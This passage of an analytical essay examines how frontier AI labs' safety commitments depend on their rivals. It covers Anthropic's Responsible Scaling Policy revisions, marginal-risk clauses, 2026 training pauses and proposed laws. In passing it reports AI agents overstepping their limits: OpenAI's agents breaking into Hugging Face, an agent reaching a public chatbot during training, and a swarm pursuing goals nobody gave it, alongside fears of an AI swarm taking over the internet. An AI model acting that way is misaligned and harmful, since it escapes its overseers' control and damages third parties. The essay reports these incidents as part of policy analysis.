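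No written promise to stay behind has come to light. The closest is the statement in *Core Views* that the company would be careful not to push the frontier forward. A reader who also knew that Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022 could easily have concluded that it meant to follow other labs. The RSP, published six months before Claude 3, should have corrected that impression, because Anthropic wrote there that it aimed to make more powerful models safe to use, not to prohibit them. On the public record, Anthropic broke no commitment, though outsiders can't check the private assurances. It did benefit from an impression that it did little to correct.

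The dispute matters because following and leading have different effects. A lab that always follows does harm mainly by putting pressure on the leaders and drawing in money. Its influence is also limited, because it never decides how a new capability is first introduced. By releasing Claude 3, Anthropic accepted both more harm and more influence. It could no longer answer the charge of speeding up the race by saying it was only keeping pace.

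### Version 3.0

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Regardless of what other labs do, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

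The remaining pause commitment is in an appendix about competitors and applies to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument and Anthropic can't. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

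Anthropic does not define what counts as a significant lead. If it means six months or more, probably no lab has had one since GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch AI's index. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by its enmity towards its rivals. Anthropic has adopted roughly that formula as its policy, but the leading lab's lead is nearly always close to zero.

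Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still had the appendix on competitors.

### The other labs' clauses

Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safety measures depend on their rivals before Anthropic did. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind stated that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under this section, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with a dangerous level of capability and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision when it appeared.

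Anthropic had a clause of its own by May 2025, in a footnote about changing the policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Twenty months earlier, it had ruled out this same reasoning to avoid a race to the bottom.

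| Policy | What lets the lab do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish the case as far as possible |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs not adopting similar measures | No specific conditions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releasing a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm it, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and don't meaningfully raise the overall risk |
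| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards | Admit the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Lacking a significant lead, unless all close rivals are demonstrably safe | If it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, publish the comparison; the board and the trust must approve |

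OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the four that followed Anthropic's 2023 policy, because only OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival that triggered it. But even without using the clause, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are good enough. The duty to announce a change doesn't cover that judgment. The current text may not last, since OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

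The 2026 version requires Anthropic to disclose much more than the 2025 footnote did. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other labs, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to get governments to act.

OpenAI and Anthropic handle missing information about rivals differently. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so they stay in place when it doesn't know. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all close rivals are safe. When it doesn't know, it may go ahead, and it admits that it often won't have enough information.

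Both rules get weaker as the number of labs grows. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of being careless enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, and the same chance of being close enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay. With two rivals, OpenAI would be free to relax 19% of the time and Anthropic would have to delay 81% of the time. With eight rivals, the figures are 57% and 43%, although neither company has become less careful.

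### How one lab's relaxation permits the next

These clauses make the replacement baseline company policy. A lab compares the danger if it relaxes with the danger its rivals have already created, and may relax if the difference is small. The exit counterfactual uses the same reasoning, taking the other labs as given.

But each lab is part of the others' baseline. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and three labs are at 80, 70 and 60 when a newcomer releases an equally capable model at 30. If all three have OpenAI's clause and judge the added risk to be small, each may drop as low as 31, because they must stay above the newcomer. If the newcomer then goes bankrupt, the clause doesn't require them to go back up.

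Labs can therefore fall to just above the weakest lab's score, which tends to be lower when there are more labs. If scores were random and spread evenly between 0 and 100, the weakest of three labs would average 25 and the weakest of twelve about 8. Scores can fall further if one lab has a clause like Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which didn't require it to stay above any other lab. That lab could drop from 31 to 20 if it thought the added risk was small, and the others could then drop to 21.

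OpenAI's condition that relaxing its safeguards must not meaningfully raise the overall risk may not prevent this, because each lab would apply the condition only to its own step. If ten labs each regard one extra percentage point of risk as too little to matter, they can add ten points in total while each truthfully reports adding one. The bandits in Glover's thought experiment reason the same way when each takes a single bean from every plate.

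How much each step adds depends on the kind of danger. Criminals who want help with a weapon need only one careless lab, so a second adds little. But each lab could lose control of its own model, so every careless lab adds to that risk. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the tenth still adds 3.9 percentage points, and the ten together have a 65% chance of causing at least one. A marginal-risk clause is therefore reasonable for misuse but dangerous for loss of control. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's provision on marginal risk distinguishes between the two.

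### The case for the change

Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one lab paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do safety research on the best models. In the toy model with four equal labs, one lab's departure raises each remaining lab's chance of coming first from 25% to 33%. If the lab that left was much more careful than the other three, the harm from its absence could easily outweigh the benefit of the few weeks of delay.

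Anthropic had also learned that it could not always tell when it had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even after supporting a large laboratory trial it could not show that the risk was high. It adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and considers the burden reasonable. The higher levels would have been much harder to meet, and would probably have required protecting the weights from the most capable governments. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute whose report Anthropic cites, found that the top standard of security was "currently not possible".

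The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite has made a further argument, which may be the best one. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop for years, which gave it a reason not to recognise the danger. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also thought that a lone pause in the political climate of 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money, and that governments would listen more to a lab that was winning.

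### The case against

The strongest evidence against the change is in the new policy. Anthropic describes a world in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones race ahead, then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the promise because of drawbacks it expected competition to create, but it already knew about competition in 2023. The footnote ruling out other labs' models as an excuse would have been pointless if Anthropic had expected no careless rivals.

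Critics go too far when they conclude that a promise that lapses under competition was never a constraint. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the employee who led the policy's rewrite agrees that the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. But he thinks this was mostly because everyone in the company knew that the goal was public and that its leaders supported it, not because of fear of a pause.

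Anthropic also loosened its requirements as it came closer to having to meet them. In 2023 it had promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model, and in March 2025 it dropped that kind of commitment as needlessly complex. On 14 May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. It gave reasons for both changes, and its reason for the second is plausible, since few employees could steal a model and customers were a more likely source of misuse. Still, someone who relied on the promise in 2023 would have been wrong to assume that the rules would stay the same until they took effect.

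The employee's forecast that no frontier company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy has also had a mixed record. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into another company, which is a stronger motive than a written policy, but the pause shows that a lab with many competitors can stop for a while.

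Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise to pause for a fixed time, which would have avoided its difficulty with pauses that might last for years. If a rival takes about seven weeks to catch up, a lab could promise to stop for seven weeks whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, regardless of what other labs do. That would leave time to test the model and warn others, and the lab would lose its lead for a month or two, as every leader does anyway. Limiting the loss would also give the company less reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

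Anthropic could also have offered a conditional promise of the kind Parfit discusses, in which each party agrees to act if all the others agree too. Its appendix comes close, but it depends on what competitors have already done. If every lab adopted it and none was yet safe, no lab would have to act first.

The change also affects the founding justification. The toy model's case for joining a crowded field treats a lab's extra care, q, as fixed, but q shrinks as the field grows if the lab lowers its safeguards when its rivals do. In the earlier example, one lab started at 80, 15 points above the average of the other two established labs. After all three have dropped to 31, it is no more careful than the others, and replacing it with either of them would make no difference to safety.

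## Mid to late 2026: labs hold models back, and how rivals respond

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other labs did not. Amodei says that was also the month Anthropic first had a model that it kept off general sale until June. OpenAI paused some of its training in September and held back a model, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. Each delay is a rough test of replacement because it shows how soon other labs supplied what one lab was withholding.

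| Lab | What it held back | For how long | When a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General sale of Mythos | February to June 2026 | By about May, on one hacking test |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From September 2026 | Nothing to compare |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November | Unknown, since customers could not test it |
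| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Too early to say |

### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but at first offered them only to a limited set of partners, for defending computer systems. It began selling them to everyone in June, after improving its safeguards against hackers. Amodei gave these dates in October, in a public reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the blogger thezvi reprinted. He thought the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

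The best common measure of that lead is a simulated network attack with 32 steps, run by AISI, the British government's testing institute. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in April, and a rival's model did so within about a month.

If the test is a fair guide, Anthropic kept this capability off the open market for two or three months rather than four. If it had sold Mythos to everyone in February, criminals could have tried to misuse it well before anything similar was on sale. By May they had an alternative, and after that Anthropic was withholding only its own version.

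Amodei says the hold gave many companies time to secure their systems, but for some the head start may have been short. A partner that got access when Anthropic announced Mythos in April had about a month before a rival's model could carry out the same attack. According to Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter, an unauthorized group also got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

A single narrow test can show that a rival has reached a particular skill, and roughly when. It can't show that the rival's model is as reliable, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has still completed the attack, as has one that succeeds in nine. A simulated network may also lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real one. The date depends on when the testers got access to each model. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about two months before the April result, so the rival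 took about three months, not one, if counted from February. The test also has no bearing on biology or the automation of AI research.

Amodei's dates also make Anthropic's seven-week lag on Epoch AI's index harder to interpret. The lag runs from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic may have had a comparable model in February, about two months before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. That version was probably weaker than the one Anthropic sold in June, and OpenAI presumably also finished its model some time before releasing it, so outsiders can't tell which lab was ahead. Either way, the two labs were within a few months of each other.

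### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's post of 30 November that this had a "real competitive cost". TechCrunch links the pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one, an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

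A pause in training leaves no product for rivals to match, so the only way to judge their response is by what they did in the meantime. They kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is a weak source that mostly reposts other outlets' news.

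In China, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 by August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. If that lag holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as April's Mythos would appear around the end of 2026.

OpenAI still lost little ground. By November, its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had put it second on Artificial Analysis's index. That model was the most direct replacement for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so the effect was a delay of weeks or a couple of months.

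### Six weeks of pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

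According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the pause, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time. The company moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 security holes and began training sensitive models on isolated computers.

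Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Faster progress also means that a lab gives up more by pausing. The testing group METR, which had researchers inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much improvement as twelve weeks did a year earlier.

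Whether a rival benefits from the delay will become clear only when Anthropic releases the model in 2027. Anthropic will have lost first place because of the delay only if a rival reaches the same level less than six weeks before that release. A rival that got there earlier would have been first anyway.

### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against the November announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The company had also already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk.

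The prospectus both supports and weakens the charge. A false statement to investors can bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the company could have started in November or its chips and data would have been ready.

Amodei has conceded part of the point. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes his admission that Anthropic chooses what goes into its risk reports, however long they are. As a remedy, he proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders such as METR's staff who work inside a lab with employee-like access. They could in principle confirm a start date, but thezvi finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

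The suspicion that the delay served Anthropic's interests rests on timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Amodei's essay came out eleven days later, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise can't be attributed to the essay alone, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at that close, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches also points out that the products Anthropic could sell that quarter arrived on time.

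All this is reason not to treat the delay as proof of sacrifice. It has much less bearing on whether the delay did any good, since six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal are just as useful if investors like them. The Mythos hold is better evidence that Anthropic will give something up, because it kept a finished product from paying customers for four months. But Anthropic is the only source for the February date too.

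### Amodei's two essays

In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that labs should slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

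He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every lab admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic would do at once. He also proposed that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with countries like China. He wrote that some coordination between companies would need government support because it was legally difficult, presumably under antitrust law.

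Rivals responded within days. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The chief executives of four American labs had agreed that the field should slow down, though each could have slowed down alone. The American and Chinese governments, which were best placed to slow the whole field, showed no interest in doing so.

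The second essay contains Amodei's fullest account of why he builds AI. He wrote that the risk depends on the choices of whoever builds the technology and on the societies that govern it, and is not the fixed roll of the dice people imagine. He also wrote that where a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously".

This is a version of the claim that AI will arrive anyway, and it has the same weakness. With many capable developers, one lab's refusal does not decide whether anybody builds AI. But one lab's precautions cover only its own models, and among ten equal labs it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being first. As the field grows, a single lab has less influence over how AI is built, as well as whether it is built, unless other labs adopt its precautions.

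Amodei therefore relies heavily on the race to the top. He claims that Anthropic could this way make the total risk lower than if it did not exist. His evidence is mostly about hiring. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and almost without fail those companies soon take more interest in it. Thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates name the practice because it helps them get hired. He also notes that a company that races to stay ahead in order to spread good habits encourages other companies to race too.

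Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe safe development was impossible. Only the first reason depends on who else is building. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included everybody, and suspects he would not. If that suspicion is right, the number of rivals is not why Anthropic keeps building.

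### What he wants in law

His proposed law has five parts. Labs would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block them. Evaluators would work inside each lab. A waiting period would slow self-improvement, and a regulator would stop any lab from training or deploying a model above set capability levels without matching safeguards.

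The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose on every lab would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. After training a significantly stronger model, a lab could not use it for work on future models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already does this on its own, but for only 14 days, which is a fair measure of how long it thinks it can hold back without a law.

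Anthropic had privately asked for something weaker. A draft bill it was promoting in Congress leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or badly hurting over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal rules that let states go further. By the time the second essay appeared, Anthropic's lobbyists had promised to revise the bill.

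### The employees' letter and OpenAI's limits

In July, before Amodei asked the government for help, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs signed a letter urging Washington to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and Anthropic joined them, Axios reported. Some signatories worked for companies that publicly expressed much less concern.

Altman and Brockman published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want the industry to limit how far a superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They argue that a system far beyond its makers' understanding might escape their control even if it does what they intend. Before crossing each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were ready. The first threshold would concern whether people can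 still monitor what a model is doing.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests to decide when a lab is approaching a threshold. OpenAI has published its models' scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared thresholds on 22 November, concedes that labs' scores are hard to compare and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. The published scores come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

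Altman and Brockman's view of competition had changed since 2023. That year, in *Governance of superintelligence*, they and Sutskever wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence might take a global surveillance regime, and gave the rapidly growing number of developers as one reason it would be so hard. They did suggest that the leading labs could agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year. In 2026, with more developers, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and asked other labs to commit to the same. They argue for common standards so that a careful lab does not lose ground to a careless one, but do not explain who would enforce the standards or what would happen to a lab that ignored them.

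### Why a binding rule changes the baseline

A lab that pauses alone leaves the replacement baseline unchanged because its rivals are free to do what they would have done anyway, whereas a law that covers those rivals changes the baseline by changing what they do.

In the toy model, suppose four equal labs have a combined rate of reaching the dangerous capability of one a year. If one lab stops for six weeks, the expected arrival is delayed by only about ten days, because the other three carry on. If all four stop, the delay is the full six weeks. Pausing alone also lowers a lab's chance of being first from 25% to 22.9%, while a common pause leaves it at 25%.

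The lab that pauses alone is therefore trading ten days for 2.1 percentage points. If it believes that its extra care is worth more than sixteen months of preparation, the trade is a bad one, and by its own reasoning it should keep going. Under a common rule it gives up nothing and the question never comes up. (The sum leaves out whatever the lab does with its six weeks. Better protection for Anthropic's weights is worth having whatever Google does.)

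The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result for precautions, for example in the earlier case where the leader has a skill of 0.9, its rival has 0.8, each knows the other's skill, and enmity is at its maximum.

| Rule | Who wins | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| Leader alone promises at least 0.6 | Rival | 0.5 | 50% |
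| Law requires at least 0.6 from both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

Under the law, the leader can go slightly above the minimum, because the rival could overtake it only by dropping below 0.6. The result in the middle row is less bleak than the usual argument against pausing alone. The leader's promise makes it lose the race but still lowers the danger, because the rival can win while taking more precautions. This depends on the rival taking every precaution it can without losing the race, since disaster would be certain if it took none.

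American law doesn't bind a lab in Beijing. If a developer outside the law's reach has a skill of 0.5, the leader can't keep its safety above 0.4 without being overtaken, so the legal minimum has to fall to 0.4 as well. A national law can therefore require only as much care as the country's lead allows. Amodei estimates that lead at six to twelve months and would protect it with export controls on chips.

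Critics of the proposed law worry more about the labs and officials it would empower. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion in new money can bear the costs of testing, evaluators and a waiting period more easily than a lab trying to catch up. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the regulators who could switch it off. UA.News recalls that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this argument is happening in public.

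These objections are directly relevant to the number of labs. A law that discouraged new entrants would lengthen the replacement lag, giving the remaining labs more time to be careful. It would also leave a few companies with more power, which is what OpenAI's founders feared in 2015.

### A former employee's doubts

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team building its research infrastructure, and left in the late summer of 2026. He wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 26 November 2026) that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

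Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. If people believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh counts the withdrawn promise to pause as one of the company's concessions to competition.

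He argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese labs better models to distill, and by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He is more troubled by what he calls its dogmatic and hawkish views of its competitors and of China, which he thinks have held back cooperation. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by saying that it can't trust others to lead. Judging them more charitably would weaken that justification, so it has a reason to go on judging them harshly.

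Meanwhile, he saw rivals come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He considers OpenAI's release of its perplexity scores a gesture of good faith, because labs guard such figures closely, though he acknowledges that OpenAI may favor a measure that suits it. He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for letting evaluators in and delaying its next model, and thinks it is now extremely well placed to influence the field.

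Zarkesh's list of harms is plausible, but it is testimony, and he doesn't estimate how much later the same progress would have come without Anthropic. The earlier evidence suggests that the company affected the timing of ChatGPT by a matter of months. His point about rivals is stronger, because Anthropic's case for continuing depends on its being more careful than they are, and a more careful OpenAI narrows that difference.

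The same fact can also count in Anthropic's favor. If OpenAI changed because of Anthropic, that strengthens the case that Anthropic was worth founding, even though it weakens the case that Anthropic is needed now. If OpenAI changed because its own agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic gets little credit for the change. Both causes probably contributed, since Altman matched the promise on evaluators within days of Amodei's essay but paused training after incidents at OpenAI.

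Anthropic does not appear to have answered Zarkesh directly, but Amodei had already answered much the same charge in his October reply to Calvin. Calvin's complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's remark, after a White House agreement on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei listed things that had cost Anthropic money, including the Mythos hold, safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He also said that the company was cracking down on distillation. He defended being at the frontier by arguing that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from there, and agreed that the remark about second place could have been handled better.

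In the November essay, Amodei goes further. He acknowledges that leading also accelerates the field, and adds in a note that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could have kept part of its influence and sped up the race less by staying a little behind, as it had once planned to. Amodei does not estimate how much influence it would have lost.

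## When a founding justification expires

Zarkesh saw Anthropic's rivals come to share many of its concerns. In the first section's toy model, a change like that could end a lab's case for existing, but the arrival of more labs never could, because each new rival reduced how much extra care a founder needed to offer. The model gave that result only because it left out the resources a lab uses even if it never comes first. A frontier lab employs researchers who might have worked on safety elsewhere and spends money that might have funded that work.

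### Adding a fixed cost

Suppose that N equal labs compete. Let B be the gain if this lab, and not a typical rival, reaches a dangerous capability first. Let H measure the harm of speeding things up, and let C be the fixed cost of the talent and money that the lab absorbs. In invented units, the lab's net value is

B/N − H/(N(N−1)) − C

The first two terms shrink as N grows, as they did in the first section, but the fixed cost doesn't shrink at all. With H = 12 and C = 1:

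| Labs (N) | Net value if B = 12 | Net value if B = 6 | B needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −4.00 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.29 | −0.46 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.07 | −0.53 | 11.3 |
| 11 | −0.02 | −0.56 | 12.2 |
| 13 | −0.15 | −0.62 | 14.0 |

When B is 12, the lab does more good than harm in a field of three to ten labs, but more harm than good in a field of two or of eleven or more. With two labs, the harm from speed cancels the gain. With eleven, that harm is tiny, but the lab is so unlikely to come first that its gain is smaller than its fixed harm. Growth in the number of labs can therefore strengthen a founding justification and later end it. If the rivals become nearly as careful as this lab and B falls to 6, the lab is not worth having with any number of rivals.

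The decline at the end comes entirely from C. If C were zero, a lab worth founding as the third would still be worth having as the hundredth. If C were 0.5, the lab's value would stay positive up to 22 labs. If C were 2, the lab would at best break even, and only when there were three or four labs. So what a lab's people and money would otherwise be doing matters as much as the number of rivals, and nobody has measured it.

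The choice of N matters too. Taken literally, the formula gives −0.15 if N counts the thirteen developers above 10^25 FLOP, and 1 if N counts only the three or four within six months of the best model. For a leading lab, N should be closer to the smaller count, because the lab's influence depends on its own share of the effort. But a leading lab also absorbs more talent and money than an average one, so its C is higher.

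B can also fall because the lab succeeded. Suppose there are five labs, and B fell from 12 to 6 because the rivals copied this lab. If the rivals would keep their new habits without the lab, staying is worth −0.4. Founding the lab was worth 5.6, because whichever lab comes first is now at least six units more careful than it would have been. So founding the lab can have been right even if continuing it is now wrong. Staying is worthwhile only if the rivals would lose more than 0.4 of those six units once the lab was gone.

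### Five premises and how to test them

A safety-motivated lab's founding justification usually depends on five premises: AI would come anyway, the lab does little to speed it up, the lab is safer than whichever one would take its place, rivals copy its good practices, and it would stop when it should. Any of these can become false, so each gives the justification an expiry condition, provided that somebody decides in advance what would count against that premise.

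*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), by Joe Carlsmith, who studied AI risk for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for about seven years, argues that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the danger of developing it. The only viable justifications, in his view, appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it. If he is right, a lab's justification expires once every serious rival would stop if that lab did. A treaty with inspections would show that, and so might public promises in which each lab names the rivals whose agreement it needs. OpenAI's leaders took a partial step in this direction in November 2026, when they asked every lab to commit to never building a superintelligence that would take control away from people. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026),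 they also argued that without shared standards, a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same.

The obvious test of whether a lab adds little speed to AI development is its replacement lag, the time rivals take to match its new model. If no rival does so within six months, the lab is setting the pace, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for most of 2023. A short lag proves less, because rivals may be moving quickly only in response to the lab. Evidence of such reactions also tends to come out late. Three and a half years passed before Reuters reported that rumors of Claude had hurried the release of ChatGPT.

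Finding out whether a lab is safer than its replacement would require the same outsiders to run the same tests at both. This has recently become more feasible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models from the inside. METR has also had researchers inside Anthropic, so it may be able to compare two direct rivals. It would need both companies' permission to publish the comparison, and each has a reason to refuse if it expects to come out worse.

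If rivals adopt a practice soon after one lab does, and before any law requires it, the lab can reasonably claim some credit. The premise that rivals copy the lab can expire because they stop doing so. It can also expire because the practice becomes law, since rivals would then have to keep it up even if the lab closed.

The hardest premise to test is that the lab would stop when it should. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on its doing the right thing at a significant cost to its business, especially a crippling one. The best available evidence is what a lab has already given up by choice while its rivals were gaining. A pause after an accident is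 weaker evidence, because the accident may have forced it.

### The three labs in December 2026

The table applies the five premises to the exit counterfactual.

| Premise | DeepMind (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
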